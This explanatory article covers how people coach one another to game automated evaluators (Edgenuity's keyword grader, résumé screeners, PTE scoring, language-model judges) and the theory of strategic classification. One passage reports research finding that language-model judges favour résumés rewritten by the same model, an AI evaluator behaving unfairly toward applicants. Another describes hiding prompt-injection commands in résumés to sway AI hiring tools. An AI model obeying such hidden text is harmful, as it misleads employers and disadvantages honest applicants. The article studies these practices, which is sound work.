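# How people coach each other to satisfy AI evaluators, and what the evaluators can do about it

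## AI evaluators, and what counts as gaming them

An AI evaluator is a system that turns a person's submission or behaviour into a score, a rank or a decision. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, schools and testing companies use them to mark essays and spoken answers, and websites use them to rank products, posts and businesses. People who face the same evaluator tell each other what raises the score. Giving such advice, for free or for money, is coaching. Some coaching makes people better at what the operator wants to measure, but following advice that raises only the score is gaming.

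A well-known case dates from the start of the 2020 school year, when the pandemic had moved Los Angeles schools online. A twelve-year-old there got 50 out of 100 for his first history homework, a set of short written answers on a platform called Edgenuity. He told his mother, Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, that the mark had appeared less than a second after he submitted the work. She studied the correct answers, which the platform displayed at the end of each assignment, and concluded that software was checking his answers for particular words. From then on he wrote two full sentences and added a string of words related to the topic, and he got 100% every time. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* reproduces a post in which Simmons wrote that he "went from an F to an A+ without learning a thing".

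Edgenuity explained the rule on its own website: on some questions, an answer got 0% if it contained none of the keywords and 100% if it contained at least one. On other questions, the mark rose with the number of keywords, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*. Some other pupils searched the web for the keywords, and one left them out of some answers to avoid attention. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* records that others got full marks by copying the question into the answer box. More than 20,000 schools used the platform, including schools in 20 of the country's 25 largest districts. Short answers made up only a small part of the work, so the effect on final grades was probably limited. Teachers could also override the software, though pupils told reporters that teachers seldom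 seemed to. Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), a post on an education blog, reports Edgenuity's position that its scores guide teachers and do not replace their grading.

### The evaluators in use in 2026

Edgenuity's marker is one of the simplest kinds of evaluator, which match words and fields. Many employers run similar software on job applications. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) describes how an applicant tracking system extracts the text and fields of a résumé, compares them with criteria for the job, and then ranks the applicants or routes them to a human reader. Extra keywords can raise an applicant's rank, from twenty-first to fifth in Dartmouth's illustration.

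Testing companies mostly use trained scorers, which are statistical models that developers fit to answers already marked by human raters, so that they predict the mark a rater would give a new answer. Pearson, the education company, has scored its English test PTE Academic by machine since 2009, with one engine for writing and another for speech. People take the test to get into universities and to qualify for permanent residency in Australia. In one task the candidate writes an argumentative essay of 200 to 300 words, and in another studies a chart or picture for 25 seconds and talks about it for 40. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), Pearson's own account of the test, describes a set of rules called the content gatekeeper, which gives zero to a response that is off topic, unintelligible, of inadequate length or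 in another language. Edgenuity's keyword check had no comparable safeguard against answers that were just lists of words.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do scoring that used to need a purpose-built model. The operator describes a good submission in ordinary words, and the model grades a submission or picks the better of two. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) contrasts this with keyword matching, because a language model can draw inferences from a whole résumé. The paper also notes that journals and conferences have begun to experiment with language models in peer review. Language-model judges also react to features that have nothing to do with quality, such as an answer's length, its position in a comparison, or a fluent and authoritative tone (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026; *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*,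 2026).

Ranking systems put things in order, so one can rise only if another falls. Search engines rank web pages, and review platforms rank restaurants. People have long manipulated both, using "link farms" (groups of sites built to push a page up the search results) and false reviews. The families overlap in practice. An employer may filter applications by keyword, have a language model grade the rest, and interview the applicants at the top of the resulting list.

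### Why a trick passes from one person to the next

A scoring rule is the function that an evaluator applies, whether or not the people it scores can see it. Dana Simmons had to work out Edgenuity's rule only once, and any pupil on the platform could then use her post. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, a law review article about people who manipulate automated decisions, attribute the fact that tricks work for other people to the uniformity of the rule. At any moment a machine applies the same model to everybody, whereas human assessors differ from one another, and the same assessor may judge differently on another day.

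Humans also go by rough indicators, so people can game them too. But a flourish that pleases one examiner may irritate the next, and candidates do not choose their examiners. Suppose a trick works on three human markers in ten. Anyone who passes it on is offering a 30% chance, and a friend's success with it is weak evidence about what will happen to the next person. Under a single fixed rule the same trick tends to work for everyone who submits that kind of answer or for no one, and a few honest trials settle which. (A few and not one, because a language model may grade the same text differently on different runs.)

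Many employers can end up screening applicants by one vendor's rules. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software decides whether to recommend job applicants based on how they play a set of online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, and 42 of its models screened people for more than one company. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In an older experiment, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and the pattern of rejections fitted independent decisions very closely.

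Neither study measured gaming. We infer that a trick would carry over from one employer to the next for the same reason rejections do, and for the 42 shared models this is close to certain, because the software is the same. The contrast with the older experiment needs more care, because researchers made up those applications. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak ones would be rejected repeatedly even by judges who had nothing in common.

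A uniform rule can't always be gamed. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, another legal study, argues that people can game decision-making software in only a narrow range of situations, even when the operator discloses a good deal about it. Much depends on how closely the features the software measures track the quality that matters, and on how easily people can change those features. Keywords in a short answer tracked quality poorly and were easy to add.

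### The test for gaming

The construct is the quality that an operator wants a score to measure, such as command of English or fitness for a job. Nobody can observe it directly, so the evaluator measures something related to it. An exploit is a repeatable way to raise the score without raising the construct, and gaming is the use of an exploit. Improvement raises the score by raising the construct.

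Bambauer and Zarsky illustrate this with a program that estimates people's health from their food purchases and fitness trackers. Someone who responds by exercising and eating well changes both the estimate and their health, while someone who buys carrots without eating them and straps the tracker to the dog changes only the estimate. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early theoretical paper on scoring people who respond to the scoring rule, limits the word "gaming" to methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules". Bambauer and Zarsky's usage also includes lies, which makes it more practical for someone who runs an evaluator, because a false claim and a legal loophole distort the score in the same way.

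This test for gaming depends on something nobody can see, so Pearson's researchers, Hughes and Clesham, look at the response itself. They define construct-irrelevant response strategies as ways of answering that bypass or obscure the skill being tested. They treat gaming as a spectrum, on which responses vary in how irrelevant they are to the skill, how much they misrepresent the candidate, and whether the candidate intends to deceive. Some candidates put on a British accent, speak like a robot, or break off a sentence they were asked to repeat, because coaches have told them that the machine rewards it. Hughes and Clesham place this behaviour on the spectrum whether or not it works, while the stricter test would count it as gaming only if it raised the score.

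They also have figures showing how blurred the line is between gaming and honest answering. Two human raters who independently judged the same responses for gaming agreed on 1,530 of 2,000 essays and 823 of 1,000 spoken answers, or roughly 80%. Even that may overstate how reliably they can identify gaming, since two people who both think most answers are honest will agree on most answers by default. Pearson's detection software accordingly gives each response a number between 0 and 1. An operator who needs a yes-or-no answer has to pick a cut-off, and reasonable experts will dispute the cases near it.

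Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study effort instead of responses. In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't observe the actions and receives only features, such as test marks. Each feature rises, with diminishing returns, as the person puts more effort into the actions that affect it. The operator decides in advance which actions are worthwhile. Effort spent on those actions counts as improvement, and effort spent on any other action that raises the features counts as gaming.

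Their example is a class with a test and homework. Studying helps with both, cheating helps only with the test, and looking up answers online helps only with the homework. Say that an hour of study contributes 2 units to each, an hour of cheating contributes 3 to the test, and an hour of copying contributes 3 to the homework. Taken singly, each piece of work favours the dishonest student. But a student who drops an hour of study needs two thirds of an hour of cheating and another two thirds of copying to keep both marks where they were, which comes to an hour and twenty minutes. In general, studying holds its own if

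(study's yield on the test ÷ cheating's yield on the test) + (study's yield on homework ÷ copying's yield on homework) ≥ 1.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when this holds, the teacher can weight the two marks so that the student's best plan is to spend every hour studying. If the 3s are changed to 5s, the swap takes 48 minutes, the sum is four fifths, and no choice of weights achieves this. More complex formulas also fail if higher marks never lower the grade, because a student who gives up studying can match both marks and have time left to raise them.

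With a single feature, the condition is that an hour of study must raise the score at least as much as an hour spent on the trick. Edgenuity graded short answers on one feature, keywords, and a student could type a list of them in seconds. Coaching makes the condition harder to meet because it reduces the time a trick takes. Working out a trick may take days but copying one takes minutes, so a grading scheme that favoured honest work last year can stop doing so once somebody posts the method on a forum. The model's weakness is that it assumes the operator knows how much an hour of each activity raises the score, people respond perfectly to those rates, and the operator's list of worthwhile actions is right.

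Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop that list and ask what causes what. Suppose a software company's screening model favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and add to, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, they have improved. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions change the prediction and leave the skill where it was. The company's records may look the same in both worlds. Miller, Milli and Hardt define the improvement that a scoring rule f brings about as

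I(f) = E[Y after people have responded to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the true quality and E is the average over everyone the rule scores. If I(f) is above zero the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because the measure is an average, a rule can pass while a large minority games it, and the paper gives a version for individuals as well. The definition has an odd corner too: a rule to which nobody responds comes out at zero and so counts as encouraging gaming.

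The paper shows that scoring only the causes of a quality is too simple a rule for avoiding gaming. A low resting pulse is a symptom of fitness, not a cause, but for most people the practical way to lower it is to exercise, so a score built on pulse could still do some good. The effect of a score depends on which change is easiest for the person. The paper's main theorem is that designing a rule that brings about improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal relations among the features. Scored submissions alone will therefore not usually reveal whether a popular behaviour is gaming. An auditor would have to teach the behaviour to some people at random and then compare them with the rest on a measure that the evaluator does not use.

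### Applying the test

Practising essays mostly leads to real improvement. Someone who writes thirty essays and gets comments on them will probably write better English, which raises their score. Part of the gain comes from knowing the format, which doesn't improve their English but can still make the score more accurate, because a candidate who has never met the task may do worse on it than their English deserves. Other kinds of preparation are harder to defend. The testing expert Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, distinguishes seven forms and counts only three (working more effectively, teaching more and working harder) as what proponents of high-stakes tests want to see.

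A template is a prewritten text with gaps for the topic, and memorising one to recite in a test of English is gaming by any of these standards. Pearson found the same spoken templates in answers to many different prompts, so the candidates had learned text that fits any question rather than seen the questions beforehand. It could trace each essay template in its collection to a test-preparation website or a forum. Using stock phrases to link paragraphs is not gaming, since an essay without any would be badly organised. Pearson's raters adjust a score when memorised text makes up a significant proportion of the response and the rest neither adequately addresses the prompt nor makes a good-faith attempt at it. They don't adjust the score of a candidate who borrows a few lines and then argues the point.

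Using a chatbot to rewrite a résumé is clearly gaming if the chatbot invents experience. If it only makes true facts clearer, the score goes up but the applicant's fitness for the job doesn't, so the rewrite is still gaming under a literal reading of the test. That seems too harsh on an applicant whose first draft undersold them. As with practising the format of an exam, it is better to ask whether the change makes the score a more or less accurate measure of fitness for the job.

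AI evaluators can also favor text written by the same model, for reasons unrelated to clarity. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common, had several language models rewrite them, and then used the same models as judges. Most of the models chose their own version over the human one, even after controls for the quality of the content. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Real employers also use other filters. An applicant who picks a chatbot to get this advantage is using an exploit, but one who already happens to use the same model as the employer is not gaming the evaluator, at least under Bambauer and Zarsky's definition, which requires a knowing attempt.

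Hiding text in a résumé is the clearest example of trying to game an AI evaluator, whether or not it works. The applicant adds keywords or commands that a human reader will not notice but the software will process. Hiding commands to the AI is called prompt injection. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a research collaboration that has studied the practice. Hidden text cannot make an applicant better suited to a job, and it is less clear whether it still raises the score. Neil Gong, one of the Duke researchers, thinks it would have been completely effective a few years ago. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* points out that many systems strip the formatting from a résumé, so the recruiter, who still decides whom to interview, sees the hidden words too.

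The test is hardest to apply to collective action. Suppose delivery workers on an app agree, much as strikers do, to refuse every job below a certain fee, expecting the software that sets the fees to raise them. If the software is meant to estimate the lowest fee each worker would accept alone, the agreement looks like gaming, because some workers are refusing jobs they would otherwise take. If it is meant to estimate the lowest fee the workers will accept as a group, the refusals are accurate, because the group has decided not to accept less. Which description is right depends on what the company can fairly claim to be measuring, and no formula can determine that. Miller and colleagues, citing work by Burrell and others, acknowledge that people can legitimately exercise control over a decision rule, whether or not the causal definition would class their action as gaming.

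### Whether gaming can be justified

Behaviour called "gaming" is not necessarily wrong. Miller and colleagues observe that the word usually reflects the judgement of whoever operates the system. Bambauer and Zarsky use it neutrally, for conduct ranging from parasitic to noble, and expect people to call the same strategy cheating when the poor use it and shrewd when the rich do.

One defence of gaming is that it does harm by destroying the information in a score, so it does little harm when the score carried little information. A marker that gives 100% for a single keyword and 50% for a child's honest attempt was not measuring much knowledge of history, and a pupil who games it spoils very little. Another defence is that the evaluator may be unaccountable. Employers typically reject applicants whom pymetrics does not recommend, without a human considering them. When Bommasani and colleagues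 ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, each applicant was recommended by at least one, so a rejection can reflect the choice of model as well as the person. They also found that 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants under the usual American standard, meaning a statistically significant gap in which the group's selection rate is below four fifths of the most successful group's. People who cannot appeal against such a judgement may see gaming as their only form of control, and Bambauer and Zarsky take that claim seriously as a matter of autonomy and the right to protest. In a column for Inc. excerpted in MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), the recruiter Deepali Vyas similarly does not blame applicants who hide text in their résumés, because employers have built systems that reward knowing how to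 talk to machines over being able to do the job.

When applicants game a hiring evaluator, the harm usually falls on other applicants rather than the employer. If forty people apply for ten interviews and a trick lifts three of them into the top ten, three others lose their interviews and never learn why. The employer still fills its ten places. In Bambauer and Zarsky's phrase, those who do not game end up "subsidizing the gamers". They are disproportionately people who lack the money, time or education to find out how the system works, or whose conscience forbids gaming it. In a remark that Fox Business quotes from The Verge, Dana Simmons attributed her son's perfect marks to having parents with graduate degrees and a liking for technology, and said that without them he would still be failing. The operator's response can hurt the same people again. Giving more weight to things applicants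 cannot easily change, such as their postcode or occupation, makes an evaluator harder to game but shifts its errors onto people who live in poor districts or do manual work.

Defenders of gaming can answer that the remedy is to publish the trick. Kleinberg and Raghavan give this some support, warning that keeping a scoring rule secret favours insiders and seldom works for long, because the decisions themselves leak information. Open coaching narrows the gap between those who know the trick and those who do not, but it never closes it completely, and the more people use the trick, the worse off anyone who has not learned it becomes. The objection that gaming displaces other people is weaker where scores are absolute, because one pupil's perfect mark on a homework question takes nothing directly from another. Gaming is therefore easiest to defend when the scorer measures almost nothing and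 does not allocate scarce places. Edgenuity's short-answer questions came close to that description, but a job shortlist does not.

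## Predicting how one person responds to a known scoring rule

An operator who expects people to game an evaluator needs to predict who will do it and how far they will go. The usual tool is strategic classification, the theory of scoring people who change what they show in response to the scoring rule. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters gave the theory its standard form in *Strategic Classification*. They begin with a school that notices that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school starts counting books in admissions, parents can fill their homes with books nobody will read, and the count will no longer predict much about how well children do.

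### The model

The model is a game with two moves. The operator goes first and publishes a rule f, which passes or fails each submission. A person with true features x then sees the rule and may submit different features, x', at a cost c(x, x'). The cost stands for everything the change takes, including money, time and effort. The person submits whichever x' gives the highest value of

f(x') − c(x, x'),

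where f(x') is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This choice is the person's best response. Anyone who would pass anyway changes nothing. Anyone who would fail looks for the cheapest change that turns the fail into a pass, and makes it if it costs no more than the pass is worth. (The original paper counts a pass as +1 and a fail as −1, so there the change has to cost less than 2. The reasoning is the same.)

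The operator's payoff is the share of people the rule classifies correctly after they respond. Correctness is judged against people's true features, which in this model don't change when they alter their submissions. The model therefore treats all inflation as gaming and leaves out students who raise their marks by studying, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds. Going first lets the operator predict the responses and choose the rule that will do best on the submissions people will actually send. Ordinary machine learning instead fits a rule to past records, assuming that new submissions will resemble them, but publishing the rule can make that assumption false.

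### One exam and one pass mark

Suppose an exam is scored from 0 to 100, and people with a true score of 70 or more are qualified. Everyone gains 1 from passing and loses 0.1 for each point by which they inflate their score, so nobody will add more than 10 points. Assume that true scores are evenly spread over the scale, and that anyone who would only break even by inflating their score does so.

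An operator who ignored gaming would set the pass mark at 70. Everyone with a true score of 60 or more would then get to 70, and one candidate in ten would pass without being qualified. If the operator raises the mark to 80, someone with a true score of 70 can just reach it and someone at 69 can't, so all the qualified candidates pass and no one else does. The same mark would be far too strict if candidates submitted their true scores.

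This accuracy requires some qualified people to inflate their scores. A qualified person at 72 needs 8 extra points to reach the mark of 80, at a cost of 0.8 for a prize worth 1. An unqualified person at 65 would face a cost of 1.5 and doesn't try. Everyone who inflates a score is therefore qualified, so if the operator audited candidates and punished inflation without also lowering the mark, the punishment would fall only on people who deserved to pass. The basic model leaves out audits, an omission that *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) addresses.

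The operator can find the right mark from a sample of people whose true scores and qualifications it knows. For each possible mark, the algorithm in *Strategic Classification* works out who in the sample could afford to reach it and counts how many of the resulting verdicts would be wrong. It then keeps the mark with the fewest errors. The method needs costs that are "separable", meaning that each state has a price and a move costs the difference between two prices. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. When a submission has many features, their prices combine into a single index, and the operator still only has to find a cut-off.

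For costs with no such structure, the same paper proves that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no method that is always efficient can find even a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are the same. These results matter for scorers that weigh many features which people can trade against one another in irregular ways, but not for an operator with a single score and a pass mark.

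Hardt and his co-authors also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what each change to a message would cost the spammer. For example, a spammer who deletes the link they want to spread loses revenue. The researchers' classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were very inaccurate. More complicated scorers can be just as easy to game. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) trained a small neural network to separate two clusters of artificial data with a narrow gap between them, and found it extremely vulnerable when the training ignored strategic behaviour.

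### The burden on honest people

The 0.8 that the candidate at 72 pays does not show up in the operator's accuracy. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, therefore measure it separately. Their social burden is the average, over qualified people only, of the least each would have to spend to pass:

burden of f = E[lowest c(x, x') for which f(x') = 1, given that the person is qualified].

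The calculation for the exam excludes the 70% of candidates who are unqualified and counts qualified people who already score above the mark as zero. The table shows the result for four marks, with errors as a share of all candidates.

| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail | Average burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 75 | 5% | 0% | 0.04 |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0.17 |
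| 85 | 0% | 5% | 0.38 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally if looking more qualified always takes more effort and looking less qualified takes none. As the mark rises, accuracy improves up to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any rule that is more accurate than the naive one must therefore place a heavier burden on qualified people. Marks above 80 are worse than 80 on both measures, but any mark from 70 to 80 is a defensible compromise. They criticise earlier work for considering only the two ends of that range. One of their examples is an aid organisation after a disaster, where the people who qualify are the least able to spend effort proving it, but false claims use up scarce supplies.

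In the exam, the first five points of increase in the pass mark remove half the errors and impose a quarter of the burden. Candidates who raise their scores to a pass mark of 75 have true scores between 65 and 75, and half of them are qualified, so an operator who looked only at the submitted scores would have no reason to fail them. The same is true of every mark from 75 to 80. Each of these marks is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is a best reply to the other's. Milli and colleagues show that these equilibria run from some lower mark up to the most accurate one, so an operator can pick one with a lighter burden.

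The trade-off is less strict when the operator can vary more than a single mark. In the conference tutorial *Strategic ML*, Rosenfeld (2024) points out that the result depends on the assumption about costs, and that many rules can be about equally accurate but impose different burdens. Levanon and Rosenfeld's *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a penalty for burden to the training objective, so the operator can control the balance. According to Rosenfeld, this can halve the burden with no loss of accuracy, though he calls the experiments semi-synthetic. The exam's operator doesn't have this freedom, because choosing a pass mark also fixes the burden.

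### When only some people have coaching

Now suppose that half the candidates take a course that halves their cost of adding a point to 0.05. They can add 20 points, while the others can still add only 10. If the pass mark stays at 80, coached candidates with true scores between 60 and 70 pass even though they are unqualified. The operator has to raise the mark to 90 to keep them out. Coached candidates then need a true score of 70 to pass, and uncoached candidates need 80. Uncoached candidates with true scores between 70 and 80 are qualified but now fail because others were coached.

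Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that an operator who must apply one rule to two groups cannot avoid errors of this kind when one group can raise its scores more easily than the other, unless a single rule happens to suit both groups perfectly. Here, a pass mark of 80 correctly sorts everyone who is uncoached, and 90 correctly sorts everyone who is coached. A mark below 80 or above 90 is worse than one in that range, whatever weight the operator gives to each kind of error. Between 80 and 90, every mistake favours the coached, because the only unqualified people who pass are coached and the only qualified people who fail are uncoached.

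Accuracy alone does not require the move to 90. Marks of 80, 85 and 90 each misjudge 5% of all candidates. At 80, these candidates all pass when they shouldn't, at 90 they all fail when they shouldn't, and at 85 they are split evenly between the two errors. Hu and colleagues show that this tie occurs when scores are evenly spread, the groups are equal in size, both errors count the same and each point is equally hard to add. If points get harder to add towards the top of the scale, the highest mark produces the fewest errors, and if they get easier, the lowest does. When the marks tie, the operator's choice determines who bears the mistakes. A mark of 90 might be reasonable for examining surgeons, but it would be hard to justify for admission to a free language course.

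The gap in burden also grows with the mark. At a mark of 80, a qualified person's average burden is 0.08 with coaching and 0.17 without. At 90, the averages are 0.33 and 0.67, and the gap is four times as large. The 0.67 includes people who give up because passing would take more effort than it is worth. Milli and colleagues prove that a higher mark never narrows the gap when qualified people in both groups start with the same features and any given change takes one group a fixed multiple of the effort it takes the other.

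They also show that this can happen even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender who raised the cut-off to guard against gaming would therefore burden creditworthy Black applicants more than creditworthy white applicants. The scores and repayments are real, but they assumed how hard it is to raise a score and did not measure it, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

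Coached candidates also lose once the operator responds by raising the pass mark from 80 to 90. Before the course existed, a candidate at 72 spent 0.8 to reach 80. With coaching, the same candidate spends 0.9 to reach 90. A candidate at 85 used to pass without spending anything and now spends 0.25. No candidate is better off than before the course existed, and most of those who pass spend more. Each still has good reason to take the course, because going without it is worse when the mark is 90.

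One response is to give everybody the course, much as defenders of gaming propose to publish the trick. The effect depends on the previous pass mark. If it was already 90, previously uncoached people between 70 and 80 gain, because they can now pass. If it was 80 and the operator raises it to 90, only the operator gains, because its errors disappear. The previously uncoached candidate at 72 now spends 0.9 instead of 0.8, the coached one spends 0.9 instead of 0.4, and the unqualified people who used to pass no longer do.

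Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the operator pays for the help. In one of their numerical cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, the operator covers 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the mark from about 0.40 to 0.55. No candidate in either group is better off, and some in both are worse off. They suggest that an operator who subsidises people should keep classifying them as before. In the exam, the operator would provide free coaching and keep the mark at 80. Everyone from 60 upwards would then pass, so the operator would lose accuracy to avoid making candidates worse off.

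There is also a limit to how far the operator can raise the mark. If a better course cut everyone's cost to a thirtieth of a unit per point, people could add 30 points and the operator would need a mark of 100, the top of the scale. Below that cost, no pass mark can keep out all the unqualified people without failing qualified ones. Edgenuity's keywords took seconds to type, which put their cost far below that level. An operator in that position has to change what the score measures by building a scoring rule designed to withstand gaming.

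### Where the assumptions fail

Rosenfeld lists more than a dozen assumptions in the standard model, and researchers have relaxed most of them, one or a few at a time. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys that work and finds that the field still lacks a concrete application in which to deploy its methods and compare them with others. For now, the model is useful for predicting who gains and who loses when a rule changes, but unreliable for estimating the numbers an operator should expect.

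People seldom know the exact rule, which can hurt both them and the operator. Suppose the pass mark is 80 but candidates believe it is still 75, as it was last year. Those between 65 and 75 raise their scores to 75 and stop, and those between 75 and 80 see no need to do anything. All of them fail, including every qualified candidate below 80. Complete secrecy works better, because when nobody knows how to inflate a score, the operator can set the mark at 70 and judge everyone correctly.

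Podimata describes work by Ghalme and colleagues on the "price of opacity", the extra error that comes from hiding the scoring rule. It can be negative, meaning that hiding the rule reduces error. But Rosenfeld, one of Ghalme's co-authors, stresses that it can also be arbitrarily bad, and concludes that openness is often in the operator's own interest. In a model by Cohen and colleagues, which Podimata also covers, the operator releases only part of the information, chosen so that qualified people can pass and unqualified people learn too little to succeed. This would be harder to do if people learn a hidden rule from one another.

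Operators do not know people's costs either. If the exam's operator believes a point costs 0.1 when it really costs 0.05, a pass mark of 80 lets through everyone who starts at 60 or above. Podimata reports that Elan and Nir Rosenfeld found that a rule built on one assumed cost has no useful guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right. They propose choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case error across a range of plausible costs. If all candidates have the same cost, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.1, that rule is a pass mark of 85, which misclassifies at most 5% of them.

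Prediction is harder when costs vary freely from person to person, and Rosenfeld cites a proof that no learning method can cope with such costs in the worst case. The value of passing matters in the same way as the cost. If a pass is worth 2 to an uncoached candidate, perhaps because a visa depends on it, that candidate will add as many points as a coached candidate to whom it is worth 1.

The model also assumes that people calculate perfectly. It predicts that with a pass mark of 80, nobody will submit a score between 70 and 80, and many will score exactly 80. Real candidates misjudge, so one may stop at 79, spending 0.7 for nothing, while another goes on to 84 to be safe. The absence of a spike at the pass mark is therefore weak evidence that nobody is gaming. According to Podimata, Ebrahimi and colleagues study people who misjudge how much each feature counts and so overshoot or undershoot.

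Jagadeesan and colleagues found that the standard algorithms are brittle when people depart from the exact best response, and proposed treating people as if they responded to a slightly blurred copy of the rule. This seems to conflict with the spam experiment, in which the original method performed well even when its assumptions were wrong. The results may differ because the experiment varied how much gaming there was and how hard it was, but still assumed that spammers respond sensibly to the rule.

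The basic model assumes that people act alone, and this is the assumption that matters most for coaching. It fails even when people only compete. If an employer interviews only ten applicants, what each applicant must do to be chosen depends on what the others do, and Rosenfeld calls learning a good rule for that case exceedingly hard. He lists cooperation between the people scored as an open question. The basic model can represent coaching only as an outside change that makes it easier to satisfy the rule, and it doesn't explain who gets coached or when.

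Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who exchanged advice in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They observe that it is hard to model in advance how such knowledge spreads, and suggest that operators start near the naive mark and raise it gradually. In the exam, if a share p of candidates have coaching, a mark of 80 wrongly passes 10% × p of all candidates and a mark of 90 wrongly fails 10% × (1 − p). An operator who counts both errors equally should therefore stay at 80 until half the candidates have taken the course. Moving to 90 on the day the course opens, before anyone has used it, would wrongly fail 10% of candidates and prevent no wrongful passes.

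## Predicting how a group works out a hidden scoring rule

Even if an operator keeps its scoring rule secret, it usually has to tell people their results, and each result reveals a little about the rule. One person's result is seldom enough to act on, but people who compare results can often work out the whole rule, or at least the part that is easiest to exploit.

### Pooling results

Suppose software marks essays by starting from a base score and adding points for length (L, in hundreds of words), linking phrases (P) and uncommon words (R):

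score = b + uL + vP + wR.

Candidates know which features count, but not the four numbers b, u, v and w. Someone who scores 52 has one equation with four unknowns, so countless rules would fit it. Four candidates then post their results on a forum, which gives them four equations.

| Candidate | Length (hundreds of words) | Linking phrases | Uncommon words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 | 52 |
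| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 | 62 |
| Cara | 3 | 6 | 5 | 68 |
| Dev | 2 | 6 | 8 | 64 |

Ana's and Ben's essays differ only in length, so 100 words are worth 10 points. Cara used two more linking phrases than Ben and scored 6 points more, so each phrase is worth 3. Dev scored 12 points more than Ana. His two extra linking phrases account for 6 of those points, and his three extra uncommon words account for the other 6, at 2 points each. Subtracting the points these features earned Ana from her score of 52 leaves a base score of 10. The group can now predict any essay's mark and see that ten more linking phrases add as many points as 300 more words, for much less work.

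A rule with k features takes k + 1 results to solve, provided the submissions differ in enough ways. Real marks also depend on things nobody posts, such as the quality of the argument, so a group needs extra results to average them out. If those other things scatter marks by about σ points, and a feature typically varies by s from one essay to the next, n reports reveal the weight of that feature to within roughly

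σ ÷ (s × √n).

If σ is 10 and the number of linking phrases has a standard deviation of 2, four reports leave a margin of 2.5 points per phrase, almost as large as the 3 points the group is trying to detect. Four hundred reports cut the margin to 0.25. No candidate sits a test 400 times, but members of a forum can pool hundreds of reported scores and detect an effect that none of them could detect alone.

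A bare pass or fail reveals less, but a group can still narrow down the rule by pooling results. Suppose the exam in the previous section had a secret pass mark of 80, and candidates posted the scores they submitted and whether they passed. The mark must lie between the highest fail and the lowest pass. If the submitted scores cover the scale evenly, that gap averages about 17 points with ten posts and 1 point with two hundred. If only successful candidates post, the group learns that the mark is no higher than the lowest pass, but not how far below it the mark might be.

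The German credit score SCHUFA comes from a secret algorithm, and a project called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites the project as a sign that secrecy leads people to learn a rule rather than stop gaming it.

How quickly a group works out a scoring rule depends as much on what its members share as on how many of them share. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), an experiment on group learning, people who could see one another's choices learned faster than people who could not. But when they saw only choices, larger groups learned no faster than smaller ones. By that logic, a thousand sample résumés may teach applicants little more than fifty would, while a thousand résumés with their scores could reveal the rule.

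### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues ask whether an operator gains by hiding its rule when people will try to learn it anyway. Let f be the operator's rule and f̂ the version that people have pieced together. Write err(f, f̂) for the share of people whom f misjudges when they adapt to f̂. Then

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

A positive price means the operator would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule. The paper mainly studies an "optimistic firm", which adopts a rule built to withstand gaming, keeps it private, and assumes that small errors in people's estimates of the rule will do little harm.

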